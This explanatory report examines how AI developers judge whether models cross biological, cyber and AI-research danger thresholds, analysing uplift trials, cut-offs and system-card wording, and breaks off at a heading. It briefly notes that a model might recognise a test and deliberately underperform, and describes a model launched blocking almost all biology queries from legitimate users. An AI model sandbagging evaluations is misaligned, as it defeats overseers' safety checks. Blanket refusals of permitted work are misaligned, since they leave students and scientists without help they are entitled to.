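# Judgment and measurement in frontier AI capability threshold decisions

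## How companies decide whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold

In published safety frameworks, the companies that build the most capable AI models list abilities they would consider dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and say what they will do when a model acquires one. Before releasing a new model, a company tests it for those abilities and then announces whether the model has them. The announcement mixes test results with staff opinions, and readers often cannot tell which claims are based on tests and which on opinion.

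A hypothetical case shows how measurement and judgment mix in these decisions. A company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can "significantly help" a person with a basic science degree to make a known biological weapon. Its staff test a new model on 200 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. They decided beforehand to treat a score of 60% as a warning sign, because a dozen virologists scored about that. The model scores 57% without web search and 63% with it. In a small trial, volunteers who used the model planned the laboratory work slightly better than those who did not. The company then publishes one sentence saying that the model does not cross the threshold and that the risk is low.

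The 57% and the 63% are measurements, meaning results that another team could reproduce from the same model, test and scoring rule. The published sentence is a judgment, because it depends on someone's opinion and another competent person could reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. Other specialists might decide that the 63% is the figure that matters, since real attackers have web browsers, and announce the opposite without either group having made an arithmetic mistake. Making such a judgment is proper, but readers can easily mistake it for a measurement in a document full of percentages.

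### Frameworks, thresholds and the documents that report on them

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. By December 2025, twelve companies had written frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in the framework, that triggers stronger safeguards or further review. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. OpenAI calls its thresholds "High" and "Critical", while Google DeepMind calls its own "Critical Capability Levels". The frameworks began as voluntary documents,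 but GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describes them as a foundation for later rules in California, New York and the European Union.

AI companies define danger thresholds by what a model can do, although the aim is to prevent harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's reasons. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An aviation regulator can cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because it has data on past flights and understands how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They could set thresholds by the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger because better methods keep reducing the amount needed to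 produce a capable model. Ability is a compromise, more closely related to harm than computing power is and easier to test than risk. The Forum's list of questions it could not yet answer includes how to determine when a model has crossed a threshold.

Companies report these decisions in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a single model and reports its capability and safety tests. It usually contains the determination, the company's formal statement that the model has, has not, or may have crossed a capability threshold. A risk report periodically assesses risk across all of a company's models and safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering every model it has released and some it uses only internally. That version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as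 current on December 2.

### Seven points at which judgment enters

Between the framework and the published determination, people make choices at seven points. In the invented case they are these:

1. The wording of the threshold. Someone wrote "significantly help" and left the amount open.
2. The choice of test. Someone decided that troubleshooting questions could stand in for making a weapon.
3. The cut-off, which is the score on a particular test that a company treats as a sign that a threshold may be near or crossed. Someone picked 60%, and picked the virologists.
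4. The test conditions. Someone decided whether the model could search the web, and how hard to work at getting its best performance.
5. The weighing of conflicting results. One score fell below the cut-off, one above it, and the trial found a small effect.
6. The determination. Someone had to turn all this into "does not cross".
7. The risk rating. "Low" adds assumptions about safeguards and attackers to the finding about ability.

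Readers can use this list to examine each company decision described below. In real documents, companies use judgment at each of the seven points, and they often admit it.

On wording, the admission comes from the industry's own trade body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety compared its members' thresholds for biological weapons as they stood in May 2025. All of them turned on uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than without it, and all of them qualified the uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". Because nobody has defined these words, the Forum wrote, developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable and how much calls for action. It added that this subjectivity makes it hard to compare one company's standard with another's. Five of the wordings it reproduced show the problem:

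| Company | How much help | To whom | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift" | someone who is not a subject-matter expert | other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | "significantly assist" | people with a basic science or technical background | online resources as of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | "significantly assist" | an actor with few resources | no baseline in the threshold |
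| Microsoft | "significantly lowers the barriers" | a low-skilled actor | no baseline in the threshold |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | novices with a basic technical background | tools available in 2021 |

The baseline in the last column matters about as much as the adjectives. Uplift over the tools of 2021 grows as AI in general improves, while uplift over whatever is available today can stay flat even as every model becomes more capable. Two companies could therefore test the same model, agree on every result, and still disagree on whether it crosses the threshold. Some of these wordings have since changed, but Anthropic's July 2026 policy still includes "significantly help".

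Companies choose among tests that stand in for the real danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common kinds. A company can compare a new model's scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe. It can test for a "bottleneck", a skill that specialists believe amateurs lack and cannot succeed without. Or it can have volunteers simulate a long portion of an attack harmlessly, some with the model and some without. The simulation comes closest to the real danger but takes far more time and people than a quiz. In cybersecurity the usual test is a "capture the flag" puzzle, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system. The Forum acknowledges that these puzzles reproduce only limited aspects of a real attack, and that developers often do too little to check whether a test measures what they think it does.

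Evaluators can score the same set of answers in different ways. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, contrasts reporting the average share of correct answers with estimating which of several underlying skills the model has mastered, and the two results are not directly comparable. The paper proposes that evaluators publish a card justifying such decisions, beginning with what a higher score should mean.

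The Forum considers setting the cut-off among the hardest steps because it requires translating a technical score into a judgment about real-world danger. A common solution is to use the performance of human experts as a baseline. If a novice using the model does much worse than a virologist with a doctorate, the company concludes that expertise is still a bottleneck. The Forum points out that this assumes help below expert level is not dangerous enough to matter, which no test result supports by itself. The baseline also has weaknesses, because it depends on how much time the experts had, whether they could look things up, and what incentive they had to try. Where direct evidence is lacking, companies rely on specialists' opinions and add a safety margin. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are test scores below the capability threshold that trigger closer examination.

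Companies also have to choose the conditions of the test. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect refusal rather than a lack of knowledge, and companies often test a version that refuses less. They also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through better instructions, tools and extra training. The Forum advises matching what realistic attackers could do, which requires a judgment about who the attackers are and how much trouble they would go to.

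Companies have no formula for combining test results. In its biosafety brief, the Forum recommends drawing on several tests and other sources of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to settle the matter, but says it is still unclear which combination would. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a threshold has been passed, and that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Under that policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing it, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

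Determinations made this way can rest on quite different grounds. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It had also surveyed sixteen employees for the decision, and it described the assessments involved as "more subjective than we would like". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that in November the company determined that it had met a threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models. A reader who sees only the verdict will not know whether it rests on an assessment of a current model or on expectations about future ones.

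A model's risk rating depends even less directly on test results. Under Anthropic's policy, the company assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, so it can find that a model has crossed a threshold and still rate the risk as low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes graded claims about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and calls severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company "very unlikely". These grades are judgments based on a great deal of evidence, and another reader of the same evidence might have chosen "unlikely" instead.

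### Why a test cannot prove that an ability is absent

A model that completes a task in a test can do that task, but a model that fails might still succeed under other conditions, such as with different instructions or tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

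An example that is old by the field's standards shows how much a test result can depend on the software supporting the model. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, one type of flaw. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Both the 5% and the 71% are valid measurements, but a company with a cut-off of 50% would have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

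Most determinations have been rule-outs, or arguments that a model is below a threshold. In the usual rule-out, evaluators reason that a model with the dangerous ability could do a certain task, that this model cannot do it, and that it therefore lacks the ability. The logic is valid, but the first premise depends on specialists' opinion that the task is a real bottleneck, and they may have picked the wrong one. A model that is very poor at devising new pathogens might still help with some other stage that nobody tested. The second premise is inferred from the model's failure in tests, and that inference is sound only if the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

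Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long pessimistic about AI risk, regard the limit as fundamental, with one partial exception. If the worry is that people will misuse a model, testers do not need to find everything it could ever do. They only need to be better than attackers at finding what it can do, and they have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current testing meets even this standard, and testers lose their advantage if someone steals the model. The problem is worse if the worry is that a model will act on its own, because it might recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

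Tests alone cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but not every rule-out is weak. Much depends on how far the model is from the threshold. The Forum observes in its report on capability assessments that when a model is far away, even a large measurement error would not put it near the threshold, whereas for a model already close, a small gain in score may mean real progress towards danger. A rule-out is decent evidence if the model had generous tools and still failed every relevant task by a wide margin, but such margins have been disappearing.

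Companies run into saturation when models score so high on a test that it no longer separates safe from dangerous levels. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced the third version of its policy in February. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

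The company could not reach a conclusion because its three-step argument assumed that being able to do the task was necessary for the dangerous ability, and nobody had shown that it was sufficient. So when a model passes, the company can no longer use the argument to show that the model is safe, but it has not shown that the model has crossed the threshold either. In such cases, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. That is probably sensible, but it is a judgment about how to act under uncertainty rather than a conclusion drawn from the test scores.

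### How much the published frameworks leave open

A company could limit its own discretion by writing a more exact framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far the twelve published frameworks do this. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each framework received a score on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the headings and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

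Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criterion most relevant to thresholds is how well a company defines its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and most of the rest scored below 10%. Stelling and colleagues observed that companies often describe what they will tolerate in subjective terms such as "severe" or "acceptable", without conditions, numerical or otherwise, that an outsider could check. They likewise criticized thresholds that refer to "meaningful uplift" without specifying what counts as meaningful.

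Most companies describe in words the outcomes they want to prevent, and Meta scored 75% on that criterion. The total scores are low because companies do not give probabilities or document how they decide how much risk to tolerate. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm fairly concretely: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But it does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can work out whether it has set the threshold for "meaningful" assistance at the right level.

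The study also has limitations. Its scores measure documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a terse framework does badly. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious. Anthropic's score refers to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since rewritten. SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42, and disclosed this. The scoring also depends on judgment, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not sharp. They put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. To address the role of judgment, Stelling and colleagues published the quotation and reasoning behind all 780 scores, which lets readers see exactly where they disagree and is more than most system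 cards offer for a single determination.

Some thresholds can be worded more exactly. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes achieving a full generation of model improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. People can still disagree about what counts as a generation, but much less than about what counts as "meaningful". Google DeepMind's wording, by contrast, has become less exact. Its framework once gave double the rates of 2020 to 2024 as an example of a substantial acceleration of AI research, but the next version replaced that figure with a comparison to "historical rates".

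## Biological weapons thresholds in Anthropic's system cards, 2025–2026

Anthropic released two models in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Before the release, it had to decide whether either could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, compared with what they could do with 2023 tools. A model over that threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. The *System Card* (2025) for the pair explains why Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 and not to Sonnet 4. Both decisions drew on the same tests, most of them about biology.

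### The planning trial and its cut-off

In the most realistic test, groups of eight to ten people from outside Anthropic had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each assisted group's average score by the control group's.

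The control group scored 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13% and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reported that the Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the control group and the Sonnet 4 group 1.70 times as high, presumably using unrounded scores. Every participant made critical failures, with or without a model.

Under Anthropic's cut-offs for this trial, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, so a literal reading of the cut-offs would have cleared the model. Anthropic instead called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", but did not define "sufficiently close".

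The error bars support that caution. Anthropic published them for the scores but not for the ratio it compared with 2.8. That ratio is uncertain because the control group's score is small and has a margin of error half its size. If the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been exactly 2.8.

Treating the ± figures as 95% confidence intervals and the groups as independent gives a rough range for the ratio. Under Fieller's method, a standard method for the ratio of two averages, the limits are the values of r at which the gap between 63 and 25r equals √(13² + (13r)²). The uplift for Opus 4 is then between about 1.6 and 5.4, which runs from comfortably acceptable to significantly dangerous on Anthropic's scale. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives about 1.0 to 3.6. On this reading, the trial results do not rule out an uplift above 2.8 for either model,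 although Anthropic concluded from them that Sonnet 4 "does not meet the ASL-3 bar".

The statistical case for ruling out Sonnet 4 depends partly on what the ± means, which Anthropic did not define when describing the trial. If it is the standard deviation of the participants' scores, the ranges are narrower. Opus 4's would still include 2.8, while the top of Sonnet 4's would fall to roughly 2.8.

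No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5, because with a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference from the control score, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

Anthropic attributed the figure of 2.8 to "our threat analysis" and did not show the derivation. Elsewhere in the card, it said it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. It keeps some of its biological cut-offs private because they are sensitive, though it shares the full assessment with outside testing partners. It acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker proxy for a real attack, which also takes hands-on skill, materials and persistence,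 but said it had used "a similar uplift threshold" to be conservative. So 2.8 appears to be an estimate about real-world danger that Anthropic applied to a written exercise. Outsiders cannot reproduce the figure, though the decimal point makes it look measured. They also cannot tell whether a cut-off of 2.5, which Opus 4 would have exceeded, would have been equally defensible.

### Why one model got the safeguards and the other did not

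The trial was one of several tests that Anthropic weighed. Its main results for the ASL-3 threshold were these:

| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift | 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more significant risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | same | 72% | 63.5% |
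| Virology questions with images | expert average of 22.1% | above | above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Extended questioning by specialists | none | substantially more risk in some areas | some improvement, too little to increase harm |

The table supports the view that Opus 4 was the more worrying model, but it does not clearly support ruling out Sonnet 4. On both long virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% rule-out mark, in a middle range where Anthropic's own rule called for "additional evaluation". Anthropic said that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", which was true, but the relevant figure for a rule-out decision was 50%. The company also disclosed that the Sonnet 4 group in the planning trial had used an earlier, probably less capable version of the model. It planned more testing and did not expect the results to change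 its conclusion.

There was still a reasonable argument for the decision. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had an uplift of 1.53 in the same kind of trial and which Anthropic had already released without ASL-3. If a new model adds little to the danger of one already in use, releasing it is easier to defend than its absolute scores suggest. But this argument is based on the change from one model to the next, so it holds only if the earlier decision was right.

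Anthropic made a precautionary designation for Opus 4, which means it treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold without saying that it had. OpenAI has made such designations too. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model had passed the threshold, and called the safeguards "a precautionary, provisional action". This wording makes clear that no test proved the danger, but it is harder to tell from the card why 2.53 was too close to 2.8 and why 55% was not too far above 50%.

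The argument for applying safeguards before a threshold crossing is proved is that leaving a dangerous model without them could do far more harm than applying them unnecessarily. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. Applying them is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C. If H is a thousand times C, the company should act on any probability above 0.1%. Waiting for proof would then be a bad policy, especially since a model's failure on tests cannot prove that it lacks an ability. By the same reasoning, ruling out the threshold requires much stronger evidence than taking precautions, because the company has to be confident that p is very small. Anthropic published no estimate of p for either Opus 4 or Sonnet 4. In effect, it judged that p was high enough to justify the safeguards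 for Opus 4 and low enough to go without them for Sonnet 4.

Precaution also has drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it launched Claude Fable 5, a later and stronger model, with "almost all biology queries blocked". This mostly affected students, doctors and scientists with legitimate questions.

### Opus 4.5 and the next threshold

By November 2025 Anthropic was applying ASL-3 to its strongest models, and the open question was whether they crossed the next threshold, CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). To cross it, a model would have to raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic determined in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model did not cross the threshold, but admitted that the rule-out was "less clear" than the company would like.

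The central measurement was again an uplift trial, this time with PhD-level experts working on a harder written virology task over four days. Anthropic had registered in advance that it would count either an average uplift above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important signal of growing capability. Experts using Opus 4.5 scored 66.8% on average, an uplift of 1.97, and made an average of 5.8 critical failures. In the equivalent trial of Opus 4, the uplift was 1.82 and experts made an average of 8.36 critical failures.

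An uplift of 1.97 implies that the control group scored about 33.9%. The cut-off was twice that, or 67.8%, so the model would have reached it if the assisted group's average had been one percentage point higher. Anthropic ruled the threshold out for Opus 4.5 at 98.5% of its cut-off, although it had considered Opus 4, at 90% of its own cut-off in the May trial, too close for a rule-out.

The difference arose partly because the cut-offs meant different things. The 2.8 cut-off marked the edge of acceptable risk, whereas Anthropic described the cut-off of 2 as a highly conservative early signal. The experts' plans averaged nearly six critical failures, and a single one would probably have made a plan unworkable. An uplift of 2.05 would therefore not have shown that Opus 4.5 could transform a state programme. Other results were mixed. The model exceeded the rule-out cut-offs on three of six computational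 biology tasks, as earlier models had. An outside expert who questioned it for two days found that, unlike its predecessors, it produced some credible ideas for enhanced biological threats. Anthropic called this a preliminary warning sign.

Anthropic also acknowledged that the weakest part of its assessment was its limited knowledge of state weapons programmes. Such information is partly restricted, so the company could not say with confidence which abilities would make a difference to a programme. Better test scores would not solve that problem. A reader can tell from the card that the determination was a judgment, and roughly why the company was unsure of it.

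The two decisions show how much discretion Anthropic has. It counted a near miss against the model in May but not in November, and nothing it had published beforehand required either treatment. That discretion let Anthropic protect people from a threat it had not proved, but it could also let a company under commercial pressure clear a model it should have held back, without changing any scores. There is no evidence that Anthropic acted in bad faith over Opus 4.5, but an outsider could not easily tell whether the decision was sound or too lenient.

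### CB-1, CB-2 and a change of wording

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it replaced this scheme with two chemical and biological thresholds. CB-1 covers known weapons and is worded much like the threshold that applied to Opus 4, while CB-2 covers novel weapons, whose effects could be far worse. In its first risk report under the new policy, Anthropic called the novel-weapons scenario "inherently uncertain" and rated the risk from its models as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

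Within a few months the company had reworded CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, sets the two versions side by side:

| | Policy version 3.1 | Policy version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "significantly help" threat actors | "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who uses it | for example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
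| How much of the work | creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | the whole process, where the team would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist |
| Scale of harm | far beyond COVID-19 | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant, and said its earlier arguments that the threshold had not been reached would also hold under the new wording. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks company policies, points out that Anthropic made this interpretation on its own and that regulators or outside reviewers might disagree.

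The new text is more exact and, in one respect, stricter, because it covers weapons on the scale of COVID-19 and not only far worse ones. But a model must be more capable to "functionally substitute" than to "significantly help", just as a good research assistant can significantly help a professor without being able to replace one. The change therefore makes the threshold stricter in one way and looser in another, which is more than a clarification.

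In June 2026, less than two weeks after rewording the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, did not cross it. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That description is very close to the threshold's old wording. Someone applying the old text could reasonably have concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, although they would still have had to show that the uplift extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19. Under the new text, the model fell short because it could not stand in for a leading specialist. The rewording may have been a sincere improvement, but it also made the decision to rule out CB-2 easier to defend.

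Anthropic gathered less new evidence for its determination on Opus 4.8. It ran only automated tests, with no expert questioning and no uplift trial, because it considered the model weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below CB-2. It then repeated its conclusion about Mythos Preview. This method requires less testing, and Anthropic explained it openly, but it makes both decisions depend on the earlier judgment.

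It also required Anthropic to show that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.8 scored higher on two tests. In the first, which tested whether the models could get past the safety checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believed that the automatic grader had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. In the second, which tested how well the models could predict the performance of RNA sequences, Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768. Anthropic then added an analysis restricted to the most promising sequences, arguing that only those matter in practice, and there Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic arrived at them after seeing the results, and nobody knows whether it would have looked as hard for flaws in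 scores that favoured its conclusion. Anthropic reported the original scores and its reasons for discounting them, so readers can at least assess its reasoning.

### Mythos 5.1 and "some uncertainty"

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released an improved version of the same model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. In the opening summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

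The body of the card is less certain about CB-1 than the summary, which reads as though the question were settled. In the body, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, that it had treated earlier models as having those capabilities to be conservative, and that the new results suggested the model "may" cross the threshold. More than a year after Opus 4, the company was still acting on precaution. It has little reason to settle the question, because once the safeguards are in place the answer doesn't change how it releases the model, and it says in the same card that it may spend less time on such questions for this reason.

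The roles of measurement and judgment in the CB-2 decision had changed since 2025. Mythos 5.1 reached most of the benchmarks that Anthropic had set for its automated tests, including the 80% mark on both long virology tasks, where it scored 81% and 87%. On the RNA design test, which 57 specialists had also taken, it did better than three quarters of them at designing sequences and 90% of them at predicting how sequences would perform. Anthropic regards success on such tests as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, so it had to rule out CB-2 based on people's judgments of what the model was still bad at.

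Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond a simple web search, to 4, for the rare insights of a world leader in the field. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic identified four weaknesses from these sessions that it considered "disqualifying": the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature, and gave unhedged estimates and impractical plans. Deciding that these weaknesses disqualify a model is a judgment rather than a measurement, and Anthropic marked it as one with phrases such as "in our estimation". It did not say how much improvement in any of the four would have reversed the decision.

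CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, so the card's most relevant evidence against the rule-out is probably an exercise that compared generalists with experts. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had sixteen hours to work out how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams included experts in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. The exercise was small and defensive, and experts in plant disease are less scarce than the specialists whom CB-2 describes, so the result does not show that the model crossed the threshold.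 But Anthropic did not explain why the experts' complaints should outweigh it.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the public evidence, agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2 but objected to how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The reviewers wrote that the determination depended too heavily on the subjective ratings of what may have been fewer than ten experts. They suspected that the model's score on the RNA test understated its ability because Anthropic had given it too little compute. Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had let outsiders examine the model for other risks but had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological conclusions. Their agreement is some reassurance that the decision was not lenient, though they relied on the evidence Anthropic chose to publish.

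As with Opus 4, Anthropic did not base its safeguards solely on whether it judged that a model had crossed a threshold. It maintained that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2, but gave both wider safeguards than its weaker models, restricting access to dual-use biology research. This is a sensible precaution in case that judgment is wrong, but it also means that readers can no longer tell how worried the company is from the threshold determination alone.

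### Opus 5.5 and the models judged by comparison with it

Anthropic made the same two decisions for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September. According to its Transparency Hub, which summarizes its system cards for general readers, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and "found" that it did not reach CB-2 (Anthropic, 2026). It again applied the wider biology safeguards. "Found" is stronger than "in our estimation", the phrase used in the Mythos 5.1 card, and makes the same kind of conclusion sound like a test result.

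Anthropic extended its conclusion about Opus 5.5 to Claude Sonnet 5.5 because Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most tests. It used similar comparisons to rule out CB-2 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, on which it ran only automated tests. Anthropic also estimated that Sonnet 5.5's relevant abilities were no better than those of the older Claude Opus 5 and well below those of Opus 5.5, which gives the Sonnet 5.5 decision some independent support. The estimate also implies that Opus 5.5 was a considerable advance on Opus 5 in the abilities that CB-2 is about, so the judgment on Opus 5.5 is the one that most needs checking.

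## OpenAI's precautionary designations and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Two months after Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without saying that it had crossed a threshold, OpenAI took a similar step with one of its own products. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set test scores in advance as warning signs and leave it to staff to decide how to interpret them. When scores have been high, OpenAI has applied safeguards while leaving open whether the model is over the threshold, whereas Google DeepMind has looked more closely and then announced that the model is still below it.

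### Who decides at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at "High" makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI may not release it without adequate safeguards. A model at "Critical" opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and it needs safeguards even during development.

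Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests, each with a cut-off that OpenAI calls an "indicative threshold". They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as questioning by experts or a laboratory study. It then recommends what to do, and senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees the process. Outside experts and testers take part when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it.

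The scores are not binding because, according to the framework, a determination "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests are. If no test reaches its cut-off, the group may conclude that the model is below the capability threshold. But the framework does not specify what must follow if some tests reach their cut-offs, or how many would be enough.

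### "We have decided to treat this launch as High"

OpenAI gave its first High designation in biology to ChatGPT agent, a system released in July 2025 that browses the web and operates software for its user. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability", though it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is roughly the threshold for High. In a public post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without safeguards like OpenAI's.

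The statement is open about the decision but vague about the evidence. A company could have written it whether it thought the probability that the model could help a novice make a weapon was 2% or 80%. Definitive evidence is almost impossible to get, because nobody will let novices try to make a real weapon.

The test scores do not explain the timing either. Zachary Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, found in *ChatGPT Agent* (2025) that the model performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not designated. OpenAI still had reasons to be cautious in July, although they did not include a new measurement. The new product could do more on the web, and OpenAI had been preparing since June for models that came close to the threshold.

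OpenAI relied on this designation in later ones. It treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent". It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In March, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card (2026) that this was the first general-purpose model with "mitigations for High capability" in cybersecurity. The phrase describes the model's safeguards and doesn't establish whether it has High capability.

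By GPT-5.6, a family of three models, OpenAI was wording its positive and negative findings differently. It was "treating" all three models as High in biology and cybersecurity, which describes a decision about how to act, but it stated as fact that none of them "reach" High in self-improvement. If anything, the evidence supports stating the positive finding as fact and the negative one as a decision, since OpenAI's own framework, like Barnett and Thiergart, treats test results as a lower bound on ability.

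### Four biology tests for GPT-6 Astra

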